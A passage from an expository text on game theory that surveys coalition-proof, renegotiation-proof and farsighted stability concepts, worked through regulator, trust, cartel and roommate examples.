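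This last step leaves out the possibility that player 1 also votes for 231, which gives player 3 two coins even after breaking the deal. Suppose player 1 chooses between 231 and 321 by a fair coin toss, while players 2 and 3 use a separate toss to vote together for either 213 or 312. The average payoffs are (2, 1.5, 1.5), and no player can improve on them with a fixed vote. If players 2 and 3 agree to move to 231, player 3 can raise its average payoff to 2.5 by switching again to 321, so their agreement is not self-enforcing.

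The result still holds, because players 2 and 3 have another plan. Player 2 votes 231, player 3 votes 321, and player 1's vote decides between them. Each averages 2.5, and neither can do better by deviating alone. Players 2 and 3 can always find a plan of this kind, though they may have to randomise their votes together, so no CCE of the five-coin game is coalition-proof.

### Excluding strategies instead of choosing a profile

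A group that cannot agree on a single strategy profile may still agree on which strategies to avoid. Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, illustrates this with three players who divide a dollar by majority vote. If all three vote for divisions that give everyone at least a quarter, each also receives $100, whatever happens to the dollar. The game has no CPNE because the players still compete for the remaining quarter, but they all have an interest in avoiding proposals that give anyone less than a quarter.

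Ambrus models such an agreement as a restriction, a smaller set of strategies for each member of a coalition. A restriction is supported if, for every member, best replies to beliefs that the other members will keep to the restriction always give a strictly higher expected payoff than best replies to beliefs that make an excluded strategy optimal. The comparison keeps beliefs about outsiders fixed, since they cannot see whether the coalition has formed.

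The procedure starts with all strategies, applies every supported restriction at once, then looks for new restrictions among the strategies that remain, and stops when there are none. In the game with the reward, it leaves exactly the generous proposals. The final set is never empty, even though one player may belong to many coalitions with different aims, because each player has a most optimistic belief at every step and no supported restriction can exclude the best reply to it. Michael Chwe's largest consistent set is also never empty in finite games, but for different reasons.

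The drawback is that the procedure can be imprecise. It excludes nothing in the plain five-coin game, because any vote, even one that puts the voter last, is a best reply to the belief that the other two have already agreed to put the voter first. Under that belief the voter expects three coins, and no restriction can offer more. The procedure also excludes no strategies in the trust game, partly because planning to return the money does not lower player 2's payoff if player 1 chooses Not.

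When the procedure does exclude something, it can exclude a CPNE. Ambrus constructs a three-player game whose only CPNE lies outside the final set. All three players would rather move to another part of the game, whatever happened there, and the CPNE survives only because that part contains no coalition-proof agreement. This is a strong objection to CPNE, because the existence problem can distort its predictions even in games that have one. Strong Nash equilibria, by contrast, always lie inside Ambrus's set.

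### Minimising the gain from deviation

Liu and colleagues give up the demand for full stability and look for the correlated strategy that leaves coalitions the least to gain. Their minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE) is a distribution π that minimises

max over S and â_S of (1/|S|) · Σ E[uᵢ(â_S, a₋S) − uᵢ(a)],

where the sum runs over the members i of S, and â_S is a joint action to which the coalition S could switch. This is the largest average gain per member that any coalition can obtain. A minimum always exists, although it may be well above zero.

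In a Prisoners' Dilemma example, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. The MASE tosses a coin to decide which player defects, so each player averages 0.5. Whether players deviate alone or together, the most they can gain is an average of 0.1 each. At mutual defection, they could each gain 0.4 by both cooperating.

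But this criterion counts deviations that are not credible, such as the joint move to cooperation, after which each player would defect. It also averages gains as if members could compensate one another. In the trust game, for example, the MASE has player 1 always choose Trust and player 2 return the money one time in three. The largest average gain from deviating is 1/3, but player 1 gets only 2/3 on average and would be hard to persuade to agree, since choosing Not guarantees 1.

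To compute a MASE, Liu and colleagues set up a game between a correlator, who picks action profiles, and a deviator, who picks a coalition and a deviation. In every round, each side adds random noise to the scores and then chooses its best reply to the opponent's past choices. The average of the correlator's choices approaches a MASE, and the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

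The number of action profiles grows exponentially with the number of players, which makes computation difficult. Finding some CCE is still computationally easy in many large games, but finding an approximate MASE is NP-hard, even if only single players may deviate, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The algorithm is practical when the players' interests overlap in a simple way. This overlap can be represented by a graph that links two players whenever both affect the same person's payoff. The running time is exponential in the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from a tree, rather than in the number of players. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence on treewidth.

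Another reason to average the members' gains is that it makes computation easier. A measure closer to Aumann's test would use the smallest gain among the members, since a coalition forms only if everyone benefits. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising this measure is NP-hard even to approximate, including in games small enough to list every action profile.

### Smaller coalitions and special games

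Limiting the size of coalitions can also give a usable answer. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, call a profile k-strong if no group of at most k players can deviate so that nobody in it loses and somebody gains. They apply this to peer prediction, in which workers label items and earn more when their reports agree with other workers' reports. In their example with 100 workers, honest reporting earns about 0.63 on average. A worker who always reports "high" averages 0.52 if everyone else is honest, but 0.92 if everyone does the same. A group therefore needs at least 28 members to gain by always reporting "high". Han and colleagues derive exact thresholds of this kind, which show how large a group must be to make honesty unstable. However, they do not require the deviation to be self-enforcing, so members of a group above the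 threshold might still abandon the plan.

Special structure can also help. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) studies a sender who has private information and chooses what evidence to show a receiver. The coalitions are groups of sender types, where each type is one possibility for what the sender knows. An equilibrium fails if some group of types could announce a deviation that only they are able and willing to join, and all of them would gain once the receiver interpreted it correctly. A greedy procedure finds the equilibria that pass. It sets aside the group of types that can obtain the highest payoff, then repeats this with the remaining types. Such equilibria can fail to exist, but Gieczewski and Titova prove existence under several conditions on the sender's payoffs and the available evidence.

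## Coalition-proofness in every subgame

The coalition-proof test assumes that each player picks a strategy once, before play begins. In a sequential game, an agreement can pass this test even if it includes a plan that nobody would carry out. The regulator game has one such agreement and one that is more credible.

### Two coalition-proof agreements in the regulator game

Suppose the regulator allows the product, the buyer plans to buy after either ruling, and the seller plans to charge the low price after Allow and the high price after Ban. The outcome is Allow-Buy-Low, which gives the regulator 2, the buyer 4 and the seller 3. The buyer cannot get more than 4 in the game, so no coalition that includes the buyer can benefit all its members. The buyer buys after either ruling, so the regulator gets 2 from allowing the product and 1 from banning it, whatever the seller charges. The regulator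 therefore gains nothing by deviating, alone or with the seller. If the seller alone raised the price, its payoff would fall from 3 to 1. That covers every coalition, so the agreement is a strong Nash equilibrium and hence a CPNE.

It still rests on an empty threat. The regulator allows the product only because the buyer would buy it even under a ban, at the high price, for a payoff of 1. But if the product were banned, the buyer would do better by not buying, which gives a payoff of 2.

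The backward induction solution, Ban-Not with payoffs (3,2,1), is a CPNE too, as a check of all seven coalitions shows.

| Coalition | What it could do | Why the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Allow, which leads to Buy-Low | Gets 2 instead of 3 |
| Buyer | Buy under the ban at the high price | Gets 1 instead of 2 |
| Seller | Change a price that nobody pays | Gets 1 either way |
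| Regulator and buyer | Allow-Not or Allow-Buy-Low | Only one of them gains |
| Regulator and seller | Allow, with either price | Regulator gets 2 instead of 3 |
| Buyer and seller | Trade at the low price under the ban | Both gain, but the seller then switches to High |
| All three | Allow-Not | Only the regulator gains |

If players can randomise, the regulator and the buyer could also agree that the regulator will allow the product and the buyer will buy it only one time in four. Both would gain, with average payoffs of 3.5 for the regulator and 2.5 for the buyer, but the buyer would then break the agreement and buy every time.

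The regulator prefers the agreement with the ban, while the buyer and the seller prefer the one without it, so neither agreement eliminates the other. The regulator therefore can't use coalition-proofness alone to decide whether to ban the product.

### A recursion on players and stages

Bernheim and colleagues also defined a stricter concept, perfectly coalition-proof Nash equilibrium (PCPNE), which applies the test again in every subgame. The definition is recursive in both the number of players and the number of stages. The number of stages is the length of the longest chain of nested subgames, counting the whole game as the first. The trust game has two stages and the regulator game has three. A proper subgame is one smaller than the whole game.

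1. In a game with one player and one stage, a strategy is a PCPNE if it gives the player the highest payoff available.
2. For any larger game, suppose that the definition is already in place for games that have fewer players or fewer stages, and no more of either. A profile s is perfectly self-enforcing if it meets two conditions:
   - (a) for every coalition J smaller than the full set of players, J's part of s is a PCPNE of the game left to J when the outsiders keep to s;
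   - (b) in every proper subgame, the part of s that applies there is a PCPNE of that subgame.
3. A perfectly self-enforcing profile is a PCPNE if no other perfectly self-enforcing profile gives every player a strictly higher payoff.

Condition (b) also limits the deviations that can upset an agreement. A coalition can no longer threaten to switch to a plan that its own members would drop later in the game.

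When the outsiders keep to their strategies, parts of the tree may become unreachable. If the regulator sticks to Ban, for example, the buyer and the seller can never reach the decisions that follow Allow. The convention here is to keep these parts in the game left to the coalition and treat them as subgames like any other, so the members must plan sensibly there too. In games without ties, removing them would give the same equilibria, because condition (b) already tests them when it is applied to the full game.

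One must also decide whether someone who has made their last move still counts as a player. Chander and Wooders (2011), in *Subgame Perfect Cooperation in an Extensive Game*, allow coalitions in a subgame only among players who still have a decision to make. After the ruling, those players are the buyer and the seller. The choice matters little for PCPNE, since the two can form a coalition whether or not the regulator still counts as a player.

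In the regulator game, working back from the seller's decision leaves only the backward induction profile, so Ban-Not is the only PCPNE outcome. The agreement that led to Allow fails condition (b) in the subgame after Ban. The incumbent's plan to fight in the entry game, which basic coalition-proofness also permits, fails for the same reason.

### Why talk changes nothing when nobody is indifferent

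More generally, in any finite game of perfect information in which backward induction never leaves a mover indifferent, the backward induction profile, b, is the only PCPNE.

The proof is by induction. The claim is clear with one player and one stage. For a larger game, the induction hypothesis is that the claim holds for all games with fewer players or fewer stages, and no more of either. By condition (b), every PCPNE must then agree with b in all proper subgames, so only the first move is left open. The player who moves first is a coalition of one, and that player's best action, given what follows, is the one in b. (If the game has only one player, the final comparison in the definition has the same effect.) So only b can be a PCPNE.

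It remains to show that b is a PCPNE. Consider a coalition J smaller than the full set. If the outsiders keep to b, each member of J faces the same comparison at each decision point as in the original game. J's part of b is therefore the backward induction profile of the game left to J, and it is a PCPNE of that game by induction, since the game has fewer players. Likewise, b is a PCPNE in every proper subgame, since each has fewer stages. So b is perfectly self-enforcing, and since no other perfectly self-enforcing profile gives everyone more, it is a PCPNE.

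In games of this kind, players who can talk but cannot sign contracts do no better than players who cannot talk. In the centipede game, for example, the first player still stops at once. Kimya's later concept, equilibrium coalitional behavior, also coincides with subgame perfection when each move belongs to a single player. Chander and Wooders propose a different solution in *The Subgame Perfect Core* for groups that can make binding agreements during play.

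The result bears on Ismail's complaint that somebody would have to enforce separate action by the buyer and the seller. Peleg (1992), in *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria*, agrees with part of it, arguing that players need to talk to settle on one of several equilibria. A theory that always picked a single equilibrium could in principle replace the talk, but in real life people can nearly always communicate, and nobody can stop a coalition from coordinating. PCPNE allows for this communication and coordination and still gives Ban-Not. The regulator can therefore rely on the ban without anyone keeping the buyer and the seller apart, as long as nobody can hold the seller to the low price.

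When a player is indifferent between actions, coalition-proofness can rule out some subgame-perfect equilibria. Suppose that Keep in the trust game gave player 2 a payoff of only 2, the same as Return. Both (Trust, Return) and (Not, Keep) would then be subgame-perfect, with payoffs of (2,2) and (1,1). PCPNE rules out (Not, Keep) because it is worse for both players. This seems right, since player 2 has a good reason to promise Return beforehand and no reason to break the promise.

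### A threat that both players would cancel

Simultaneous moves also matter, and being able to talk can hurt players who move simultaneously. Two players play the following game twice and see the result of the first round before the second. Each player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from the two rounds.

| | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| D | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
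| P | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game is played once, the players cannot sustain C, because either could get 5 by switching to D. The equilibria are (D,D), (P,P) and a randomised one worth 3/4 to each player.

With two rounds, the players can sustain C in the first by threatening to play P in the second. They agree to play C in the first round, then D in the second if both played C and P otherwise. Keeping to the agreement gives each player 4 + 3 = 7, while a player who switches to D in the first round gets 5 + 1 = 6. The agreement is subgame-perfect because (P,P) is an equilibrium of the second round.

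But suppose one player breaks it. Both then face a round worth 1 each, when they would get 3 each by agreeing to play D instead. Neither would want to back out of that new agreement, so (D,D) is the only PCPNE in the second round, whatever happened before. A player who switches to D in the first round can therefore count on 5 + 3 = 8, and playing C in that round is no longer an equilibrium. Both players play D in both rounds and get a total of 6 each.

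The basic CPNE test accepts the agreement worth 7, since no Nash equilibrium gives both players more, and rejects the one worth 6, since the other is better for both. PCPNE does the reverse. Because the players can talk between the rounds, each gets 6 instead of 7.

Carrying out this threat hurts both players, which undermines its credibility. Suppose the stage game had two more equilibria, worth (1,4) and (4,1), with actions that yield nothing in any other combination. If player 1 broke the agreement, the players could move to (1,4). Player 2 would refuse to go back to (3,3), so the punishment would stand and player 1 would get 5 + 1 = 6 instead of 7. With a matching punishment for player 2, cooperation in the first round would pass the PCPNE test.

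*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) contains some of the first applications of the concept, including cooperation over a finite horizon, competition between oligopolists, entry deterrence and rules for social choice. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) found that, as the number of rounds grows, the set of payoffs from renegotiation-proof equilibria converges to either a single point or a connected part of the efficient frontier, where no player can gain without another losing. The game in the table converges to a single point, because working back from the last round gives D in every round and an average payoff of 3 each, however many rounds there are.

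### Bargaining among three players

Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studied a game in which three players bargain over which coalition will form and how its members will share the proceeds. The player with the initiative either passes it on or makes a proposal, which consists of a coalition, a division of the proceeds, and a member who must respond. Anyone who rejects a proposal takes over the initiative. Once all the members have accepted, the coalition forms, the game ends, and anyone left out gets nothing.

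Because players can keep rejecting proposals forever, the game has infinitely many nested subgames, and the recursion that defines PCPNE has no last stage to start from. Moldovanu instead looks for profiles that are both subgame-perfect and coalition-proof in the game as a whole. This requirement is generally weaker than PCPNE, since the threat to play P in the twice-played game passes both tests separately. Moldovanu rules out such threats by requiring stationary strategies, in which a player's proposals cannot depend on earlier bargaining.

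One of his examples is a market with a seller who values an object at 0, a buyer who values it at 1 and another who values it at 2. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, the object always sells for 0.5. Suppose the second buyer is about to get it at that price. The seller and the first buyer can agree on 0.6 instead, which leaves the first buyer with 0.4 rather than nothing. Their deviation is self-enforcing because the second buyer's strategy is to pay no more than 0.5, so neither of them can do better elsewhere. In a coalition-proof equilibrium the price is at least 1, as expected when two buyers compete.

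The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members. In this market, it consists of prices from 1 to 2. Moldovanu proves that coalition-proof payoffs lie in the core whenever the underlying game is balanced, a condition that guarantees a nonempty core and that exchange markets satisfy. If the core is empty, only a coalition of two can form, and its members divide the proceeds in one particular way. If the core is nonempty but the game is not balanced, either result can occur.

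The core is empty when three players divide a dollar by majority vote. Any two players can take the dollar, and in Moldovanu's solution two of them split it equally while the third gets nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 are about to do so. Player 3 could offer player 2 60 cents and keep 40, and both would gain. But player 3 would do better by dealing with player 1 instead, whose strategy is to accept any offer of at least 50 cents, so the deal with player 2 is not self-enforcing. In the five-coin game, by contrast, no agreement is stable because everyone votes at once and player 3 has no third party to turn to.

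### Games without a last round

The definition of PCPNE is circular for an infinitely repeated game, as it is for Moldovanu's bargaining game. There is no last stage to work back from, and the subgame after each round is identical to the whole game, so checking whether a profile is a PCPNE requires already knowing the game's PCPNEs.

Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin replaced the recursion with a consistency requirement, and Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray proposed an equivalent one. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) defines a subgame-perfect equilibrium as weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for every player than another. Otherwise, players in the worse continuation could agree to carry on as if the history leading to the better one had taken place.

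Suppose the game with C, D and P is repeated forever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that players put on the future, so that a player's payoff is 1 − δ times today's payoff plus δ times the average payoff from tomorrow on. Playing P forever is weakly renegotiation-proof, because every continuation gives each player 1, so none is better than another. Repeating any equilibrium of the stage game is also weakly renegotiation-proof. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium therefore exists whenever the stage game has an equilibrium, though it need not give the players high payoffs.

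Playing C until somebody deviates and D from then on is subgame-perfect if δ is at least 1/2. It is not renegotiation-proof, because after a deviation both players would rather go back to C. But a different punishment works. If player 1 deviates, player 1 must play C for one round while player 2 plays D, after which both return to C. During the punishment, player 1 expects 4δ and player 2 expects 5 − δ. Player 2 therefore gets more than the 4 from cooperating and has no wish to cancel it. Player 1 accepts the punishment if refusing it, which gives 3 today and starts the punishment again tomorrow, is no better:

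(1 − δ) · 3 + δ · 4δ ≤ 4δ,

which holds when δ is at least 3/4. At that level no player gains by deviating from cooperation either. So sufficiently patient players can cooperate forever in a game where two rounds, or any known number of rounds, would leave them with D.

The strong version also requires that no continuation of the equilibrium be worse for everyone than a continuation of another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. This rules out P forever, because D forever is better for both. Cooperation with the one-round punishment meets the requirement, since all its continuations are on the efficient frontier. Some games, however, have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

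Xue objects to the whole approach with an example from Geir Asheim. Two players can get 3 each per round by cooperating, a player who deviates gets 4 for one round, and the only equilibrium of the stage game gives both 0. With δ = 1/2, cooperation is subgame-perfect, but every punishment that sustains it hurts both players. If they are sure to cancel the punishment, a player who deviates gets 4 today and 3 from then on. That is a discounted average of 3.5, more than the 3 from cooperating, so cooperation cannot be sustained. The only weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium gives both players 0 in every round, the worst of the subgame-perfect equilibria.

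Xue objects that the players renegotiate back to cooperation without noticing that their forgiveness encourages the next deviation. This objection is convincing in a game that goes on forever. It is much weaker in the twice-played game, because after the first round there is no later deviation to deter, so forgiving does no harm. David Pearce had earlier proposed a milder rule, under which players renegotiate only to an equilibrium that is at least as good as the original in every subgame. This rule allows cooperation in Asheim's example. Xue's own solution does too, by assuming that a player who deviates alone cannot count on forgiveness and fears the worst subgame-perfect continuation. That assumption is as extreme as assuming certain forgiveness, but errs in the opposite direction.

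In most of this work, only the full set of players can renegotiate. Miller and Watson (2025) instead let a coalition of insiders renegotiate, and the insiders also use promises and threats to influence the outsiders. Because outsiders take no part in the next negotiation, a promise to them holds only until then. If the insiders renegotiate every period, they have to pay the outsiders directly.

Ali and Liu allow any coalition to deviate but assume that deviators cannot change what everyone expects to happen afterwards. In their example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. Each gets 3 from living with her favourite, 2 from living with the other and 1 from living alone. Ann's favourite is Bella, Bella's is Carol and Carol's is Ann, so whichever two share, one of them would rather move in with the person left out, who would agree. If the choice were made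 only once, no arrangement would be stable. When the choice is repeated, Ann and Bella can stay together because everyone expects that if Bella moves in with Carol this month, Carol will live with Ann from next month on, leaving Bella alone. This punishes only Bella, but that is enough to prevent the move because it needs her consent. She would get 3 once and 1 every month after that, which is no better than 2 every month if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

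Their coalition-proof version of this idea requires the actions prescribed after every history to be a CPNE of a one-round game, in which each player's payoff combines today's result with expected future payoffs. If players are patient enough and no two have identical interests, almost any feasible payoffs can then persist, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. In the game with C, D and P, that includes average payoffs barely above 1, which both players would renegotiate if they could.

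## Chwe's farsighted stability: judging a deviation by where it may end

The coalition-proof tests reject a joint deviation if some of the deviators would then change it, even when the others would welcome the change. Xue illustrates the problem with a three-player game by Michael Chwe. Player 1 chooses U, M or D, player 2 chooses L, C or R, and player 3 chooses A or B. All three players get 0 except at the profiles in this table.

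| Profile | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, L, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M, C, B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D, R, B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| U, R, B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| U, L, B | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The only CPNE is (M,C,B), where each player gets 2. Players 1 and 2 would both gain by moving to (D,R,B), which gives them 3 each, but player 1 could then switch from D to U and get 4. The joint deviation is therefore not self-enforcing, so it doesn't count against (M,C,B). Yet player 1's switch would also raise player 2's payoff to 4, so if both players foresee it, they have even more reason to deviate.

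They could also move straight to (U,R,B). CPNE rules this out because player 2 could then switch to L, which gives player 2 a payoff of 5 and leaves player 1 with 0. But player 3 also gets 0 at (U,L,B) and can get 1 by switching to A, which would leave everyone with 1. Even if all three then moved to (M,C,B), player 2 would get 2 instead of the 4 from (U,R,B). A farsighted player 2 therefore stays at (U,R,B).

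Player 3 can still spoil the deviation. Switching to A at (D,R,B) or (U,R,B) gives everybody 0, so player 3 gains nothing at first. But players 1 and 2 would then want to move to (U,L,A), or all three would want to return to (M,C,B), and player 3 would end up with 1 or 2. Xue is right that CPNE rejects the deviation for a short-sighted reason. But if every coalition may respond and everyone looks ahead, the agreement worth (2,2,2) still survives, now because player 3 would switch to A.

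### States, moves and indirect dominance

Chwe's 1993 working paper *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, published in a journal the following year, studies coalitions that form freely, act in public and cannot make binding contracts. Before acting, a coalition considers that another might react, then a third, and so on without limit.

Chwe modelled this as an abstract game with a set of players, a set of states, the players' payoffs at each state, and a list of the moves each coalition can make between states. Players don't take turns. Any coalition may make any move open to it, and play ends at a state that no coalition chooses to leave. Only the payoffs at that final state matter.

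We can turn an ordinary game into an abstract one by taking its strategy profiles as the states. A coalition can then move from one profile to another if the two differ only in its members' strategies. We treated player 3 this way when discussing Chwe's example, by allowing player 3 to revise A or B at any time.

Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Farsightedness and Cautiousness in Coalition Formation Games with Positive Spillovers*, see the lack of a fixed procedure as an advantage. Models in which players propose coalitions in sequence are sensitive to the exact order of proposals, and they usually assume that nobody can leave a coalition once it has formed. An abstract game needs neither a fixed order nor this assumption, but it leaves out the order of moves even when the players know it.

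Foresight can keep a cartel together. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, describe three identical firms that earn 12 each if they all collude. If one firm leaves, it earns 16 and the two that stay together earn 8 each. If all three compete separately, each earns 9. Groups can split but cannot merge. A firm that looks only one step ahead leaves the cartel to earn 16 instead of 12. But then either remaining partner does better by leaving too, earning 9 instead of 8, and the first firm also ends up with 9. A firm that foresees this stays in the cartel, because 12 is more than 9.

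Indirect dominance makes such reasoning exact. State y indirectly dominates state x if there are states x = a₀, a₁, …, aₘ = y and coalitions S₀, …, Sₘ₋₁ such that, at every step j,

- coalition Sⱼ can move play from aⱼ to aⱼ₊₁;
- uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(aⱼ) for every member i of Sⱼ.

Each coalition compares the last state of the chain with the state it is leaving, and ignores its payoffs in between. If the chain has only one step, y directly dominates x. In Chwe's example, (M,C,B) indirectly dominates every other profile in the game. The chain from (U,R,B) has two steps. Player 3 switches to A, and then all three players move to (M,C,B).

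A chain shows only that play could go from x to y. Another coalition might act first and take play elsewhere, or a coalition on the chain might have a better move than its move in the chain. Which states are stable under a theory depends on how it treats these possibilities.

### Farsighted stable sets

John Harsanyi suggested in 1974 that the von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set, which Greenberg used to reformulate CPNE, should account for moves beyond the first. Ray and Vohra explain his criticism with Xue's three-state example. Player 1 can move from a to b, and player 2 from b to c. The payoffs are (1,1) at a, (0,0) at b and (10,10) at c. Under direct dominance the stable set contains both a and c, because player 1 loses by moving from a to b. But player 2 would then move to c, so player 1 should move to b.

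A farsighted stable set (FSS) is a set V of states that meets two conditions:

- no state in V indirectly dominates another state in V (internal stability);
- every state outside V has a state in V that indirectly dominates it (external stability).

In the three-state example, c indirectly dominates a, so the only FSS is {c}. Harsanyi's first definition also required every step of a chain to bring an immediate improvement, which would have prevented player 1's move to b. He dropped this requirement at the end of the same paper.

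If everyone expects play to end in V, no coalition can expect to gain by leaving a state in V. Suppose coalition S moves from x, which is in V, to some state d. If d is also in V, it does not indirectly dominate x, so at least one member of S gains nothing. If d is outside V, some state e in V indirectly dominates it, and play may continue to e. If every member of S preferred e to x, S's move followed by the chain from d to e would make e indirectly dominate x, which internal stability rules out.

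Ray and Vohra give a recursive way to find the FSS in some games. It begins with the states that nothing indirectly dominates. In the cartel example, the only such state is the one with three separate firms, because no firm can move from it. This state dominates each state in which one firm competes with a pair, so those states are unstable. The full cartel is stable because only those unstable states dominate it. If the recursion classifies every state, as it does here, the stable ones form the only FSS. The recursion always classifies every state when groups can split but never merge, because play must then run out of moves, as in a game tree.

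When coalitions can reverse their moves, there may be no FSS. Kimya (2022), in *Coalition Formation Under Dominance Invariance*, gives an example with the same structure as Ann, Bella and Carol's choice of roommates. The states are the three possible pairs. In each pair, one roommate would leave for the third person, so each pair dominates exactly one of the others, and longer chains of moves add no further dominance relations. A set with one pair is therefore not externally stable, and a set with two or three is not internally stable.

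### The largest consistent set

Chwe's largest consistent set (LCS) has a weaker requirement for stability than an FSS. A coalition has a decisive reason to move only if all its members would benefit at every stable state where the move might end, whereas under an FSS it has reason to move if they would benefit at even one.

Call a state a possible end of play from d if it is d itself or indirectly dominates d. After coalition S moves from x to d, a possible end e deters the move if at least one member of S gets no more at e than at x. A set K is consistent if it contains exactly those states from which every possible move has a deterrent in K. In symbols, x is in K if and only if, for every coalition S and every state d to which S can move from x, there is a state e in K such that

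(e = d or e indirectly dominates d) and uᵢ(e) ≤ uᵢ(x) for some i in S.

A game can have several consistent sets, and the largest consistent set (LCS) contains all the others. In the roommate example it contains all three pairs. Suppose Ann and Bella share a room. If Bella moves in with Carol, Carol may then leave her for Ann, and Bella will be worse off than at the start. This possibility is enough to deter her, and the same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. The LCS therefore exists where the FSS does not, but it does not help predict who will share.

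Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games*, point out that the two definitions are close. Requiring *every* end in K to deter a move, instead of just *some* end, gives the definition of an FSS. Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the deviators optimistic in an FSS and pessimistic in the LCS. Later critics object to both attitudes.

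When there are finitely many states, a simple procedure finds the LCS.

1. Start with all the states.
2. Remove every state from which some coalition has a move that none of the remaining states deters.
3. Repeat the second step with the states that are left, and stop when a round removes nothing.

Removing states can make other states unstable, because it can remove the outcomes that deterred a move. In Chwe's example, the first round leaves only the profiles with payoffs (1,1,1), (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,4,0). The second removes (3,3,0) and (4,4,0), since player 3 can switch to A and be sure of ending with a payoff of 1 or 2. The third removes (1,1,1). While (4,4,0) remained, player 3 could fear that after a joint move to (2,2,2), players 1 and 2 would go on to (4,4,0). Once (4,4,0) is gone, all three can safely move to (2,2,2), the only profile that remains.

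The procedure works because enlarging the set of possible ends never removes a deterrent. For any set X of states, let f(X) be the set of states from which every possible move has a deterrent in X. If X is contained in Y, then f(X) is contained in f(Y), and a set K is consistent exactly when f(K) = K. The procedure therefore never removes a member of a consistent set, because the deterrents to moves from that member are in the same set and also remain.

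The same property implies that a largest consistent set always exists, even with infinitely many states. Let U be the union of all sets X that are contained in f(X). Every such X is contained in f(U), so U is too. Applying f to both sides shows that f(U) is contained in f(f(U)). So f(U) is one of the sets in the union and is therefore contained in U. Hence f(U) = U, so U is consistent, and it contains every other consistent set.

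This argument allows U to be empty. Suppose a single player can always move from state n to any higher number, and gets a payoff of n if play ends at n. From every state, the player can move up and be sure to gain wherever play ends, so no state is stable. Chwe shows that U cannot be empty when there are finitely many states, and that every state outside the LCS is then indirectly dominated by a state inside it. *Networks and Farsighted Stability* (Page, Wooders and Kamat, 2001) uses this result to show that some network of links between people or firms is always stable in this sense.

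Chwe's more general condition requires that the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Nonemptiness of the largest consistent set* (Xue 1997) removed this restriction, so the LCS can be applied to firms that may choose any quantity of output. In Kimya's statement of Xue's condition, the LCS is nonempty if there is no infinite sequence of states in which each state indirectly dominates all the earlier ones. The player who keeps moving to higher numbers generates such a sequence.

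Every FSS lies inside the LCS. The argument that no coalition can expect to gain by leaving an FSS V shows that, after any move from a state in V, some possible end in V deters the coalition that moved. So V is contained in f(V), and therefore in U. A game with at least one state and an FSS therefore has a nonempty LCS. Kimya also proves that the FSS exists, is unique and equals the LCS if direct and indirect dominance are the same and there is no infinite chain in which each state directly dominates the one before. The roommate example meets the first condition but not the second, because the three pairs form an endless cycle of direct dominance.

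### The trust game with plans open to revision

The states are the four strategy profiles of the trust game, and either player, or both together, can revise their plans at any time. The table shows where play could end from each state.

| State | Payoffs | Possible ends of play |
|---|---|---|
| Not, Return | 1, 1 | Not-Return; Trust-Return |
| Not, Keep | 1, 1 | Not-Keep; Trust-Return |
| Trust, Return | 2, 2 | Trust-Return; Trust-Keep |
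| Trust, Keep | 0, 3 | Trust-Keep; Not-Keep; Trust-Return |

In the last row, player 1 gets 0 at Trust-Keep and can withdraw trust, which takes play to Not-Keep. Both players get 1 there, and they can move together to Trust-Return, where both get 2. At each step, those who move prefer the final payoff of 2 to what they had before moving, so Trust-Return indirectly dominates Trust-Keep.

The first round eliminates only Trust-Keep, where player 1 gets 0. If player 1 switches to Not, play can end at Not-Keep, where player 1 gets 1, or at Trust-Return, where player 1 gets 2. Both payoffs are better than 0, so nothing deters the switch.

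The other three states survive this round:

- At Not-Return, player 1 could switch to Trust, but player 2 might then switch to Keep and leave player 1 with 0.
- At Not-Keep, the two players could move together to Trust-Return, but the same fear deters player 1. If player 1 switches to Trust alone, play may stop at Trust-Keep at once.
- At Trust-Return, player 2 could switch to Keep for a payoff of 3, but player 1 might then withdraw trust and leave player 2 with 1. Player 1 has no reason to switch to Not, which may leave them both with 1.

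No further move is needed to deter the remaining ones. Switching between Return and Keep changes nobody's payoff while player 1 chooses Not, and any other joint move may end immediately in a state where at least one player gains nothing.

In the second round, play can no longer end at Trust-Keep. Player 1 can therefore switch from Not-Return to Trust and be sure of 2, so the procedure removes Not-Return. It also removes Not-Keep, because both players can move to Trust-Return and be sure of 2 each.

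Only Trust-Return is left, and a third round does not remove it. After any move away from it, play can return to it, leaving those who moved no better off. If player 2 tries Keep, for instance, player 1 withdraws trust and the two agree on Trust-Return again. So the LCS is {Trust-Return}. This set is also an FSS, since Trust-Return indirectly dominates every other state, and it is the only one because every FSS lies inside the LCS.

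Backward induction and coalition-proofness both gave (1,1) in this game. The farsighted concepts give (2,2) because player 1 can answer Keep by withdrawing trust before anyone receives a payoff. This reasonably describes two people who are still negotiating and can see each other's current plans, but not the laboratory game, in which player 2 decides what to do with the money after player 1 has handed it over. If the states were the points of the game tree, player 1 could not go back.

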